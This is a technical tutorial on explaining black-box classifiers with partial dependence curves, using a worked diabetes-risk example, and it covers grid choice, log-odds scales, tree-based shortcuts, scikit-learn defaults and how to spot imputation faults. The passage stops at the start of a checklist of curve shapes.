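# Explaining classifiers from their inputs and outputs: partial dependence curves and matrix displays of decision rules

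## What it means to explain a classifier from its inputs and outputs

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as messages into spam and not spam, or patients into high risk and low risk. Its inputs are a fixed set of variables, called features, that describe each case. A learning algorithm tunes it on past cases whose classes are already known. Many of the most accurate classifiers consist of hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can follow how they reach an answer by reading them. An analyst can instead study them by feeding in chosen inputs and recording the outputs.

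A diabetes risk model might take features from a patient's medical record, such as age, body mass index (BMI), a blood glucose value and the number of earlier diabetes-related diagnoses, and return a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for higher predicted risk. A clinic then chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and labels every patient at or above it "high risk". If the clinic can offer more follow-up appointments, it may lower the threshold to 0.3, which changes some labels but no scores. An explanation therefore has to make clear whether it is about the score or the label, because at a threshold of 0.5 a small drop in score from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label, while a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

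Clinics already use models like this one. McNulty's *EHR-based risk calculator reduces 3-year diabetes risk in patients with prediabetes* (2026) describes a calculator that estimates a patient's three-year risk of type 2 diabetes from 11 standard variables in their electronic record. Perer's *Data-Driven Healthcare*, a set of slides from IBM Research, gives a toy example that is easier to reason about. A patient with seven diabetes diagnoses, a BMI of 22 and a glucose level of 160 has a score of 0.95. With BMI at 20, glucose at 140 and the rest of the record unchanged, the score drops to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, that moves the patient from high risk to low risk. Anyone able to query the model could find this out without knowing what kind of model it is.

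### Structure and behaviour

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, distinguished between showing a model's structure and showing its behaviour. If the diabetes model were a decision tree, a drawing of its structure would show each question in order (is glucose above 140? is BMI above 30?) and the branch that each answer leads to. A display of its behaviour would show only how its outputs vary with its inputs, for instance as a curve of the score against glucose. A tree, a neural network and a spreadsheet formula would all produce the same curve if they returned the same scores. Analysts can therefore use this approach on very different kinds of model, but they cannot use it to distinguish models that compute the same scores in different ways.

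Krause and colleagues used the distinction to argue against ranking types of model by how interpretable they are. Classification rules are considered easy to interpret, but few people could make sense of a thousand of them. By 2016 researchers could already display some of what happens inside neural networks, which are considered hard to interpret. In their view, transparency is a property of the model and comes in degrees, while interpretability is a property of the representation a person looks at, which need not come from the model's internals.

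People usually call a model a "black box" when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes the method of study better than the model, because an analyst can treat even a five-line decision tree as a black box by not looking inside. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) instead reserve the term for models whose reasoning people cannot understand, and call the practice of querying them "reverse engineering".

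Methods that explain a classifier by changing its inputs assume that the investigator can run the model on any input. A hospital that runs the diabetes model can do this with any patient's data, real or invented. A patient's lawyer may have only a file of past decisions, and may not know every feature used to make them. Guidotti and colleagues raised both of these limitations but set them aside because they found too little research on either.

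### What to vary, and on which cases

An analyst with access to a classifier's inputs and outputs still has to decide what to examine. Krause and colleagues named three ways of observing the classifier's behaviour, which differ in how much of the input the analyst studies at once.

The most direct approach goes from a case to its outcome. The analyst picks or invents a patient and reads off the score, as in Perer's example. This suits a question about one person, but BMI and glucose both changed in the example, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the 0.50 fall in the score. To separate their effects, the analyst needs two more queries, one with BMI at 20 and glucose still at 160, the other with BMI at 22 and glucose at 140. If neither change alone moves the score much, the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of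 another.

One way to explain a classifier is to vary a single feature, such as glucose, across its whole range and record how the score changes, usually averaged over many patients. The partial dependence curve is the standard tool for this. It shows how the score depends on the feature overall, but not how it does so for any single patient.

The last way relates many features to the outcome at once. One group of patients may have high scores because of glucose and another because of age and a long list of diagnoses, and a curve for any single feature would mix the two groups together. A model with 11 features, each limited to five values, has nearly 49 million possible combinations of values, so any display of this kind has to group them, rank them or leave some out.

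The cases can come from three sources, which analysts often mix. Training data, the cases from which the model learned, are usually plentiful, but a model can fit them more closely than it fits new cases, so its scores on them may look too good. Held-out data, which are kept back from training, are closer to the cases the model will be used on. Simulated cases are made up by the analyst. Krause and colleagues thought them especially promising, although model builders used them much less. Their tool Prospector lets a user build a fictional patient by dragging sliders, but nothing in the model prevents a query about a patient who could not exist. Prospector greys out impossible values only where someone has specified them.

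A partial dependence curve sits between these sources. It starts from real patients and overwrites one entry in each record, so every query is partly real and partly invented. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) stress in *Causal Dependence Plots* that explanations made this way depend on both the model and the synthetic inputs. The same diabetes model may well give different glucose curves when run on the patients of a geriatric ward and on university students.

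### The argument about accuracy

The usual reason for explaining a model by its behaviour, instead of choosing one whose structure people can read, is that readable models predict less well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which take a vote among many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than the tree on all ten data sets he compared, but the gap varied widely. On breast cancer data, the forest's error rate was 2.9 percent and the tree's was 5.9 percent. On a diabetes data set with 768 cases and eight variables, the rates were 24.2 and 25.3 percent, and a clinic might reasonably accept about one extra error per hundred patients in order to use a model it can read.

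Choosing a model that people can understand sometimes means accepting worse predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features, reached 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. A rule-learning system trained on the same kind of data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and they assumed that the network had picked up the same pattern. They knew how to repair that problem, but they worried because they could not tell what else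 the network had learned.

Krause and colleagues argued that the choice between accuracy and interpretability may be a "false dichotomy". If people can interpret a model from its behaviour, regardless of what produces it, then a developer can pick the most accurate model available and interpret it afterwards. The argument depends largely on whether people can do this. Krause and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the trade-off, and they described their support as "initial anecdotal evidence". It consisted of two systems they had helped to build, Prospector and Class Signatures (which groups cases by the features they share). They reported no experiment measuring what users came to understand or whether they were right, and they called for such studies in the paper's closing section.

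Krause and colleagues cite Breiman for the opposing view, but he had already used a similar approach. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". In one of his examples, with 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest had an error rate of 12.3 percent and logistic regression 17.4 percent. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time and counted how many more patients the trees then misclassified. The errors increased most for variables 12 and 17. The coefficients of the logistic regression had suggested that 7 and 11 mattered most, so the more accurate model did not support the explanation drawn from the more readable one.

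### Where the methods came from

Researchers were explaining models by querying them well before the present interest in the subject. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers tried to turn trained neural networks into rules, often by assuming that each hidden unit works like an on-off switch. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped such assumptions. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network only to answer queries. It grows a decision tree, and when it needs more examples to choose the next question in a branch, it generates new cases that fit the branch and gets their labels from the network. On heart-disease data, the tree classified 81.8 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for the network and 71.0 percent for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. Over four data sets,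 the TREPAN trees gave the same label as their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test cases. That agreement is impressive for trees of at most 15 questions, but in the worst of the four domains the tree's label still differed from the network's about one time in seven.

Partial dependence came out of statistics. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper mainly about gradient boosting, which builds an accurate model from many small trees. To help interpret the result, he proposed plotting the model's average output against one or two features, and noted that the same plot works for any black box method, including neural networks. He wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom give a comprehensive picture of a model, but often yields "helpful clues", especially when the model has few complicated interactions. Developers still build on the idea. *PDPilot*,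 for example, is a tool for ranking, filtering and clustering these plots when a model has too many features to inspect one by one.

### An experiment on the model

Changing an input and observing the output is an experiment. The analyst sets one value, holds the rest of a patient's record fixed and can repeat the trial on the same patient as often as needed, which no clinical researcher can do. Christoph Molnar writes in his textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* that the resulting relationship is causal for the model, but not necessarily for the real world. Zhao (2024) treats "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world" as separate problems.

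The asthma rule shows the danger of mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the disease. In a model that has learned this pattern, changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk of death. That is a correct finding about the model, and the pattern in the data was real too. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that read the finding as a fact about asthma would send these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

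Even without a hidden cause of this sort, a model's response can run opposite to the world's. Loftus and colleagues built an artificial example in which they knew the truth. Parental income P raises school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

If income rises from 0.5 to 1 while funding is held fixed, salary falls by 0.75. If funding responds as it does in the equations, funding rises by 1.75 and salary rises by 1 overall. Loftus and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict salary from income and funding. With funding held fixed, the forest's predictions rose with income, even though the true direct effect of income is to lower salary. This is probably because income and funding move together so closely in the data that part of funding's effect shows up in the forest as an effect of income. The forest can still predict well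 because the two also move together in the cases it is used on.

In the clinic, too, changing a model's input differs from treating a patient. Typing 140 in place of 160 into the glucose field changes one number, but a drug or diet that lowers a patient's glucose may also change weight, blood pressure and much else in the record. The patient's real risk may not change as the score does. Breiman's warning about conventional statistical models also applies here: "The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

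A description of how a classifier responds to its inputs can support a causal claim about the world, but only with more than queries to the classifier. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, showed that the partial dependence formula is identical to back-door adjustment, a standard calculation for estimating causal effects from observational data. The shared formula is not enough to read the curve causally, and they discussed three requirements for doing so. Evidence from outside the model can also support a causal claim. The calculator that McNulty described reports the benefit a patient can expect from intensive lifestyle change or from the drug metformin, both of which a clinical trial had tested. Olchanski, Skiro and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Using Personalized Estimates of Diabetes Risk During Primary Care Visits*, had to study patients to find out whether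 showing doctors the risk estimates helps.

To explain the model, an analyst first computes the partial dependence curve of a single feature and looks in it for faults in the data or the model. Because this curve is an average, the analyst next plots curves for individual patients, then checks whether the queries combined values that rarely occur together, and measures how much of the model the one-feature curves capture. To show what those curves miss, the analyst displays many features at once, by grouping cases that owe their label to the same few features and by extracting rules from the model and laying them out as a matrix. Text classifiers need their own version of the experiment, since an analyst can delete a word but cannot raise or lower its value. The analyst must then judge how much any of these results reveal about the model's reasoning.

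## Computing a partial dependence curve

A partial dependence curve gives the average score a classifier would return if every case had the same value of one feature. To draw one for glucose, an analyst sets every patient's glucose to 100, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the model's scores. Repeating this at 110, 120 and so on gives the points of the curve. Friedman defined it as an expectation:

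PD(v) = E[ f(v, Z) ]

Here f is the model's score, v is the value given to the feature, and Z is all the other features. The expectation averages over the distribution of Z in the whole population, regardless of each member's actual value of the feature. A patient whose actual glucose is 90 therefore counts as much towards the curve at 160 as a patient whose actual glucose is 160.

Nobody has data on the whole population, so in practice the analyst averages over N real cases, called the background data, whose other features are z₁ to z_N:

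PD(v) ≈ [ f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, z_N) ] / N

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) point out in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that reading the curve as a description of the disease involves two approximations. The fitted model stands in for the true relationship, and N cases stand in for the population. An analyst who only wants to explain the model makes only the second approximation.

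### The procedure on four patients

1. Choose a feature, such as glucose.
2. Choose the grid, which is the list of values at which to compute the curve.
3. Write the first grid value into the glucose field of every background case.
4. Score all the altered records and average the scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other grid values.
6. Plot the averages against the grid values and join the points.

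Suppose a diabetes model starts every patient at 0.1. It adds 0.1 if the patient is over 50, 0.4 if glucose exceeds 140, and another 0.3 if both are true. The background data contain four patients.

| Age | Recorded glucose | Score as recorded | Score at glucose 100 | Score at glucose 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 110 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
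| 70 | 170 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The partial dependence rises by 0.55, from 0.15 at glucose 100 to 0.70 at glucose 160. This is an average, and no patient's own score rises by that amount. The two younger patients' scores rise by 0.4 and the two older patients' by 0.7, which a separate curve for each patient would show. If the model lacked the extra 0.3 for older patients, all four scores would rise by 0.4, and so would the average.

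Without that extra 0.3, the model would be additive: its score would be a constant plus a separate function of each feature. Friedman showed that in an additive model the curve describes a feature's effect completely, apart from a constant shift. The curve is also complete, apart from a constant factor, when the feature's effect multiplies the effect of everything else. It captures less of the feature's effect as the model departs further from both forms.

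Interactions mattered little in one of Friedman's two real data sets and more in the other. In the first, he predicted income from 13 other answers on 9,409 questionnaires that shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area had filled out. Trees with a single split cannot represent interactions, yet a boosted model made of them had an error of 0.60, against 0.59 for trees with 21 leaves (always guessing the median gives an error of 1). Friedman therefore used the single-split model, which is additive, so its one-feature curves left nothing out. In the second, he predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals and the type of region they came from. The error was 0.58 with single splits and 0.46 with 21 leaves, so the larger trees were picking up interactions that one-feature curves would average away.

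### Raw outcomes and regression coefficients

Plotting patients' actual outcomes against glucose would be simpler and need no model, but patients with high glucose usually differ from the others in other ways too. The same problem affects the scores in the table. The three patients whose recorded glucose is 140 or below have an average score of 0.133, and the one patient above 140 has a score of 0.90. This rise of 0.77 is larger than the 0.55 on the partial dependence curve because the only patient with high glucose is also 70 years old.

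Friedman considered averaging the model's predictions over only the cases that actually have the value in question. He preferred the partial dependence curve because this alternative mixes the effect of a feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. However, the partial dependence curve also requires the model to score combinations of feature values that may hardly ever occur in the data.

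A raw plot is worth drawing alongside the curve because it can also reveal an association that the curve hides. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the outcome for about half and lowered it for the rest. Their scatterplot of the raw data clearly showed the association, but the partial dependence curve of a model fitted to the same data was almost flat.

The curve is closer to a regression coefficient, which gives the change in a prediction when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. For a linear model, the partial dependence curve is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues note in *Model Interpretation* that the curve, unlike the coefficient, can also show nonlinear effects and works for any type of model. In the four-patient example, spreading the rise of 0.55 evenly over 60 units of glucose gives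 about 0.009 per unit. That number would mislead a clinician, because the model's score changes only when glucose passes 140.

### Where to place the grid values

Grid values are usually either equally spaced or placed at quantiles. Equally spaced values, such as 80, 100 and 120, are easy to read and cover the whole range. But if most patients have a glucose level between 80 and 130 and a few exceed 250, many of the points will fall where there are few patients. With quantiles, the same number of patients lies between each pair of neighbouring grid values. This gives more detail where the data are dense but leaves wide gaps at the high end, which may be the part a diabetes clinic cares about most. Friedman drew small marks under each curve at the deciles, the values that split the cases into ten equal groups. On an equally spaced plot, these marks show which parts of the curve are based on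 few cases.

A coarse grid can give the curve the wrong shape. With only the values 100 and 160, the line for the four patients climbs steadily, although the model's prediction jumps at 140. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) describes harder cases. A model of television audiences might predict a spike between 11:30 and 13:00, which a curve computed at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss. A fraud model might have learned to assign a higher risk to users who leave their salary at a form's default value of 60,000, and even a grid of 1,000 values could skip that number.

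For models made of decision trees, Wettenstein and colleagues propose a grid of every threshold at which any tree splits on the feature. This grid captures every step of the curve, because the score cannot change between two neighbouring thresholds. For the transaction amount in a fraud data set, 66 such values reproduced every step, while 100 equally spaced values missed some. Building this grid requires access to the trees. An analyst who can only query the model has to try a finer grid and see whether the curve changes.

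### Which cases to average over, and how many

The curve depends on the background data because they supply the mix of other features. If the analyst kept only the two younger patients in the table, the curve would run from 0.1 to 0.5. With only the two older patients, it would run from 0.2 to 0.9, even though the model is the same. A clinic that wants to know how the model behaves on its own patients should therefore average over those patients.

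Those cases can come from the training data or from held-out data, and the choice matters less here than it does for methods that measure a model's errors. Dandl and colleagues make this point, although they use held-out data in their own example, a model that classifies credit applicants as good or bad risks. Computing a partial dependence curve doesn't involve comparing scores with true outcomes, so overfitting to the training cases doesn't distort the curve the way it distorts an error rate.

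A few hundred cases are often enough to compute a partial dependence curve. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, trained tree models on 96 benchmark data sets and used partial dependence to rate how strongly each feature or combination of features affected the predictions. They then repeated the calculation with small samples as background data. With 50 cases, the ratings of leading effects differed from the full-data ratings by more than 30 percent in 18 data sets. With 100 cases, this happened in nine. They suggest computing the curve with, for example, 100 cases and again with 200, and using more if the two disagree. This is a sensible minimum, though it does not estimate the sampling error.

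### Probabilities, log-odds and several classes

Many classifiers add up their evidence as log-odds and convert the total to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.1 becomes −2.20. An analyst can average on either scale, but the results differ. At glucose 100, the four patients have log-odds of −2.20, −2.20, −1.39 and −1.39. Their average is −1.79, which converts to a probability of 0.143, whereas averaging the probabilities directly gave 0.15. At glucose 160, the log-odds are 0, 0, 2.20 and 2.20. Their average is 1.10, which converts to a probability of 0.75, whereas averaging the probabilities directly gave 0.70.

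Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they average different quantities. Probabilities are easier to explain to a clinic because, if the model's scores match real frequencies, an average of 0.70 is a prediction that 70 in 100 such patients will develop the disease. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use the probability scale for a heart-disease classifier. Their curve for ST depression, a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram, rises steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off at a risk of about 0.7 beyond 3 mm.

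Log-odds suit models that are additive on that scale, such as a logistic regression without interaction terms. In such a regression, each feature's curve is a straight line that completely describes the feature's effect. On the probability scale, the same model appears to contain interactions, because a given change in log-odds changes the probability much more for a patient near 0.5 than for one near 0 or 1. Log-odds also make changes near 0 and 1 easier to see. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubles a patient's odds but is hard to see on an axis that runs from 0 to 1.

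Averaging the labels is a poor substitute for either, because a small change in the threshold can change the curve a lot. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the four patients is high risk at glucose 100 and all of them are at 160, so the curve would rise from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.51, the two younger patients would not be labeled high risk at 160, because they score exactly 0.5, and the curve would reach only 0.5.

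With two classes, one curve is enough because the probabilities of high and low risk add up to 1. A model that sorts patients into three or more classes needs a curve for each class. If the curve for "type 2 diabetes" falls as a feature rises, the analyst has to check the other curves to see which class becomes more likely. Friedman drew these curves on a logarithmic scale and suggested plotting, for each class, the features that most help separate it from the others.

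### Centring, categories and pairs of features

Analysts often centre a curve by shifting it up or down before plotting it. Friedman shifted his income curves so that each averaged zero over the data. Wettenstein and colleagues subtract the model's average score on the unaltered background data, which is 0.325 in the example, so the four-patient curve would run from −0.175 to 0.375. Analysts also commonly subtract the curve's value at the first grid point, which makes it run from 0 to 0.55. Centring makes it easier to compare the effects of several features on one axis, but it removes the score's original level, so the reader can no longer tell whether the average patient is near the clinic's threshold.

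For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories, and Friedman drew the result as bars. In the heart-disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, chest pain has four types, numbered 1 to 4, where 4 means no symptoms. The average predicted risk is much higher for type 4 than for the other types. A line through the four points would suggest that values between the types, such as 3.5, are possible. Many models represent a category as several yes-or-no columns, one for each type. The analyst must then change all the columns together, or the model will score patients who have two types of chest pain at once.

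The same procedure works for two features at a time. The analyst overwrites both in every case and plots the averages as a surface or a heat map. For age and glucose in the example, the result is a two-by-two table, with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 for patients of 50 or under and 0.2 and 0.9 for older patients. The table shows the interaction that the glucose curve averaged away. In Friedman's garnet model, the surface for gallium and zirconium showed that each had little effect on the predicted titanium when the other was at its lowest value, and more effect as the other increased. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, includes an example that predicts bicycle rentals. Above 20 degrees Celsius, mainly humidity affects the prediction, while at lower temperatures both humidity and temperature do.

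Surfaces for three or more features are hard to draw, so Friedman recommended plotting only the one or two features with the most influence on the model. He also proposed a way to check whether a chosen set of features can be interpreted separately from the rest. The analyst computes one partial dependence function for that set and another for all the remaining features, then measures how closely their sum or product matches the model's predictions.

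### The cost, and shortcuts for trees

Each grid value requires one query for every background case. With 50 grid values and 1,000 cases, a curve for one feature takes 50,000 queries, and curves for all 11 features of a model take 550,000. A surface for one pair of features, on a grid of 50 by 50, takes 2.5 million. Running these queries can take seconds on a small model, but if the model is large or each query costs money, the analyst may have to use fewer cases or a coarser grid.

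Friedman described a faster method for decision trees that needs no background data. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on glucose, it follows the branch that fits the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the fraction of training cases at that split that took that branch. The result is the weighted average of the scores at the leaves it reaches. For a model with many trees, it does this for each tree and combines the results.

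These weights can differ from those of the plain average, because only some of the training cases may reach a given split. Suppose the four patients are the training data and a tree splits on age first and glucose second. Half of the patients are over 50, so at glucose 160 the method gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, the same as before. Now suppose another tree gives every possible patient the same score as the first tree but splits on glucose first. Only the 70-year-old reached the branch for glucose above 140, so all the weight goes to patients over 50, and the result is 0.90. At glucose 100 this tree gives 0.133. The two trees therefore have different curves, and the second tree's values are the averages over patients who really have high or low glucose, which Friedman had set out to avoid.

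Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen with path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular explanation tool that uses the same weights, and that the error may remain even with unlimited data. Friedman's shortcut changed the ratings of leading effects by more than 30 percent in 33 of their 96 data sets, nearly twice as many as when only 50 background cases were used. The errors can also change an analyst's conclusions. In a model of whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, the exact calculation showed that being of prime working age had a slightly more favourable effect for husbands than for wives, but the shortcut showed no such difference.

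Newer methods compute the plain average exactly and still avoid most of the queries. FastPD, the method of Liu and colleagues, goes through the background data once. For each leaf, it counts the cases that meet all the leaf's conditions except those on glucose. In the example, the leaf for patients over 50 with glucose above 140 gets a weight of two in four, whichever split comes first in the tree, so the result at 160 is again 0.70. FastPD can then look up the counts for each new grid value without running all the cases through the model again.

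Wettenstein and colleagues speed this up further by treating each path from the top of a tree to a leaf separately. They timed the methods on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a model of 100 trees. Computing the curves of all features at five grid values took 58.5 minutes with scikit-learn's plain average, 99 seconds with FastPD and 14.5 seconds with WOODELF++. At 100 grid values, they estimated that scikit-learn would take 19 hours, while the times of the other two hardly changed. Friedman's shortcut took 3.3 seconds at five grid values, but for a model of this kind, saving about ten seconds is now little reason to accept its errors. All these shortcuts require access to the trees, so an analyst who can only query a model still has to use the plain average.

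### Software defaults

scikit-learn (2026) brought out version 1.9.0 of its library in June, and anyone who draws a curve with it should know what it does unless told otherwise. According to scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* reference page, the grid has 100 values and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the feature. The code in Debian's *_partial_dependence.py*, a copy from an older version, spaces them equally. The highest 5 percent of glucose values therefore do not appear on the plot. Users can widen the range or supply their own values, such as the cut-offs that a clinic uses to diagnose diabetes.

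By default, scikit-learn uses Friedman's shortcut, which it calls "recursion", for tree models that support it, and the plain average ("brute") for everything else. With the shortcut, the data that a user supplies determine only the grid, and the weights still come from the training data. A clinic that passes in its own patients would therefore get a curve averaged over the developer's patients, and the plot would not show this. Setting the method to "brute" solves this problem and also avoids the shortcut's errors when features are correlated.

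The scale can change with the method. In the guide's example, a boosted classifier returns average values of about 2.47, which cannot be probabilities. For two kinds of boosted model, the shortcut also leaves out the model's starting constant, which shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The changelog in scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* lists a fix for wrong partial dependence values for categorical features in several tree models. Users of earlier versions can check a bar by writing its category into every record and averaging the predictions.

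## Using the curves to find faults in data and model

Clinicians expect the predicted risk of diabetes to rise with glucose. If the partial dependence curve dips, that expectation may be wrong, or the data or the fitted model may have a fault. Krause and colleagues describe a diabetes classifier for which the fault was in the data.

### The valley at the average glucose value

The classifier's glucose curve had a valley at the average value (around 105, according to a 2019 discussion note from Virginia Tech's *Reading Group*). Patients with average glucose therefore got lower scores than patients slightly below average, which makes no medical sense.

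A histogram under the curve, showing how many patients had each glucose value, explained the valley. Most patients had the average value. Real lab results vary, so a large number of cases at one value usually comes from how the data were prepared. Many of these patients had no glucose result, and the average had been filled in for them, a practice called mean imputation. The glucose column therefore no longer distinguished patients who had tested at the average, 105, from patients who had never been tested.

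Suppose 1,000 records contain the value 105. Of these, 900 belong to patients without a test, and 5 percent of them develop diabetes. The other 100 belong to patients who tested at 105, and 20 percent of them develop diabetes. There are 45 + 20 = 65 cases in total, so a model that fits the data well gives everyone at 105 a score of about 0.065. Patients at 100 and 110, nearly all of whom had the test, score about 0.20. The curve therefore dips at 105, and the model greatly underestimates the risk for the 100 patients who tested at that value.

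Krause and colleagues say the valley appeared because so many glucose values were missing that the average value had become unrelated to the outcome. That would pull the score at 105 towards the average risk of all patients. A deep valley is easier to explain if doctors also tended to skip the test for patients who seemed healthy.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicted death in intensive care partly from the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The predicted risk fell as the ratio rose, as it should, but it also dropped sharply at about 323. Clinicians often pinch a fingertip and skip the measurement if the colour returns quickly, so 60 percent of patients had no recorded ratio. The drop appeared because these gaps had been filled with the average of the recorded ratios,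 323.6.

The model's accuracy barely fell, because a low score was right for the 60 percent. A developer checking only the error rate would probably have missed the fault, although it could mislead doctors about patients whose true ratio was close to 323. Chen and colleagues used an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model built from small trees. Its plotted components match partial dependence curves up to a constant shift, so those curves can be used to make the same diagnosis in a black-box model.

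### Confirming the cause

A tall bar in the histogram raises a suspicion of imputation. Four steps can confirm it:

1. Go back to the original records and mark every case with an imputed value.
2. Compare the outcomes of the marked cases with those of patients who really had a similar value. If they are alike, the imputation probably did little harm.
3. Give missing values a code of their own, such as −1, or add a yes-or-no column for "glucose measured", and retrain the model.
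4. Redraw the curve. If the valley at 105 has gone and the model now gives low scores to patients without a test, imputation was the cause.

An analyst who adds the column must set it to "yes" in every record while varying glucose. Otherwise many queries will describe patients who have a glucose result but never had a test.

Knowing why values are missing also helps. Chen and colleagues trained models to use the rest of a patient's record to predict whether a measurement was missing. Urea was missing more often when a patient's temperature was between 36 and 37.5 degrees, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients without a fever.

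Filling in missing values with a feature's mean leaves that mean unchanged, so even if the original records are gone, an analyst can calculate it from the finished data and look for a spike in the curve at that value. Chen and colleagues automated this search. Their program measures how sharply each curve bends at each point, flags roughly the most unusual 5 percent of bends, and checks whether any of them is at the feature's mean. It found a spike at the mean for 4 of 13 continuous features, including one for heart rate that was hard to see by eye.

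The data can still be faulty when the curve has no spike. Some imputation methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other features. When Chen and colleagues tried two of these on the P/F ratio, both filled in values well below the level of about 1,000 typical of healthy lungs. This lowered the predicted risk for patients with ratios from 0 to 800, so it affected more patients than mean imputation did, yet it produced no obvious spike.

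It is a good habit to draw the distribution of the data next to every curve. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends this, with both plots on the same horizontal axis, so that health professionals can judge whether a curve is reliable or imputation has distorted it.

### A correlation in the model

Perer points out that reports on predictive models typically list the top features and their weights. Glucose might come first in such a list whether or not its curve had the valley, because a weight measures only how much a feature matters. Unlike the list, the curve shows the correlation between particular glucose values and the model's predictions.

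This is an association in the model, and another model trained on the same data may not share it. *Technical Report* (2019), which proposes a way to estimate partial dependence without a fitted model, includes one data set on which different models produced meaningfully different curves. An analyst can therefore train a second kind of model and draw its curve too. If both curves have the valley, the cause is probably in the data. If only one has it, the analyst should look first at how that model was fitted. The second model must be flexible enough to produce a valley, which rules out a plain linear model.

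### Prospector

Krause, Perer and Ng (2016), in *Interacting with Predictions*, built this kind of inspection into an interactive tool called Prospector. It draws partial dependence curves for the model as a whole. For a single patient, it shows each feature as a horizontal bar, coloured by the predicted risk at each value. A circular marker shows the patient's actual value, and users can drag it to change that value and immediately see the new prediction.

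A record with hundreds of features needs hundreds of bars, so Prospector can sort them by local importance, meaning how much each feature could change this patient's score. IBM's patent *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models* describes a ranking of this kind. The program tries every value of a feature found in the patient database, keeps the rest of the patient's record fixed, and looks for the value v that maximises

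|f(v) − f(v₀)| × exp( −(v − v₀)² / 2σ² ) / (σ√(2π))

Here v₀ is the patient's actual value, f is the score with that one feature changed, and σ is the feature's standard deviation in the database. The exponential term favours small changes over large ones.

In the four-patient example, the model gives the 70-year-old with a glucose level of 170 a score of 0.9. Lowering glucose to 140 reduces the score to 0.2. If σ is 30, the exponential is 0.61, and the weighted change is 0.7 × 0.61 = 0.42. Lowering glucose to 110 gives the same score, but the exponential is only 0.14, so the program would suggest 140. Dividing by σ√(2π) doesn't affect this choice, but it makes comparisons between features depend on their units. Converting glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L would divide σ by 18 and make glucose look 18 times as important.

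IBM replaces the absolute difference with a signed one to suggest changes that lower the risk. These suggestions describe the model and are not medical advice. For the same patient, lowering age from 70 to 50 would cut the score from 0.9 to 0.5, so the formula could suggest this change even though the patient cannot make it.

The ranking also treats the features as independent, because it changes only one at a time. The change in glucose alone lowers the patient's score by 0.7, and the change in age alone lowers it by 0.4. Adding these changes predicts a score of −0.2, but the model returns 0.1 when both features change. A user who moves both markers will see the correct 0.1, but the ranking does not show the interaction. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying interactions, names this as a gap in Prospector. Partial dependence also assumes that features do not vary together,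 although in real patients they do. *VINE* (2019) lists this assumption among the method's weaknesses.

The evidence that Prospector helps comes from a case study in which five data scientists used it for four months on models that predict the onset of diabetes in 4,000 patients. Such a study can show that professionals use the tool to find real problems, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they would have found the same problems with a table of summary statistics.

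### A checklist of shapes

Many faults leave a recognisable shape in the curve. None of the shapes proves its cause, so each needs a check.

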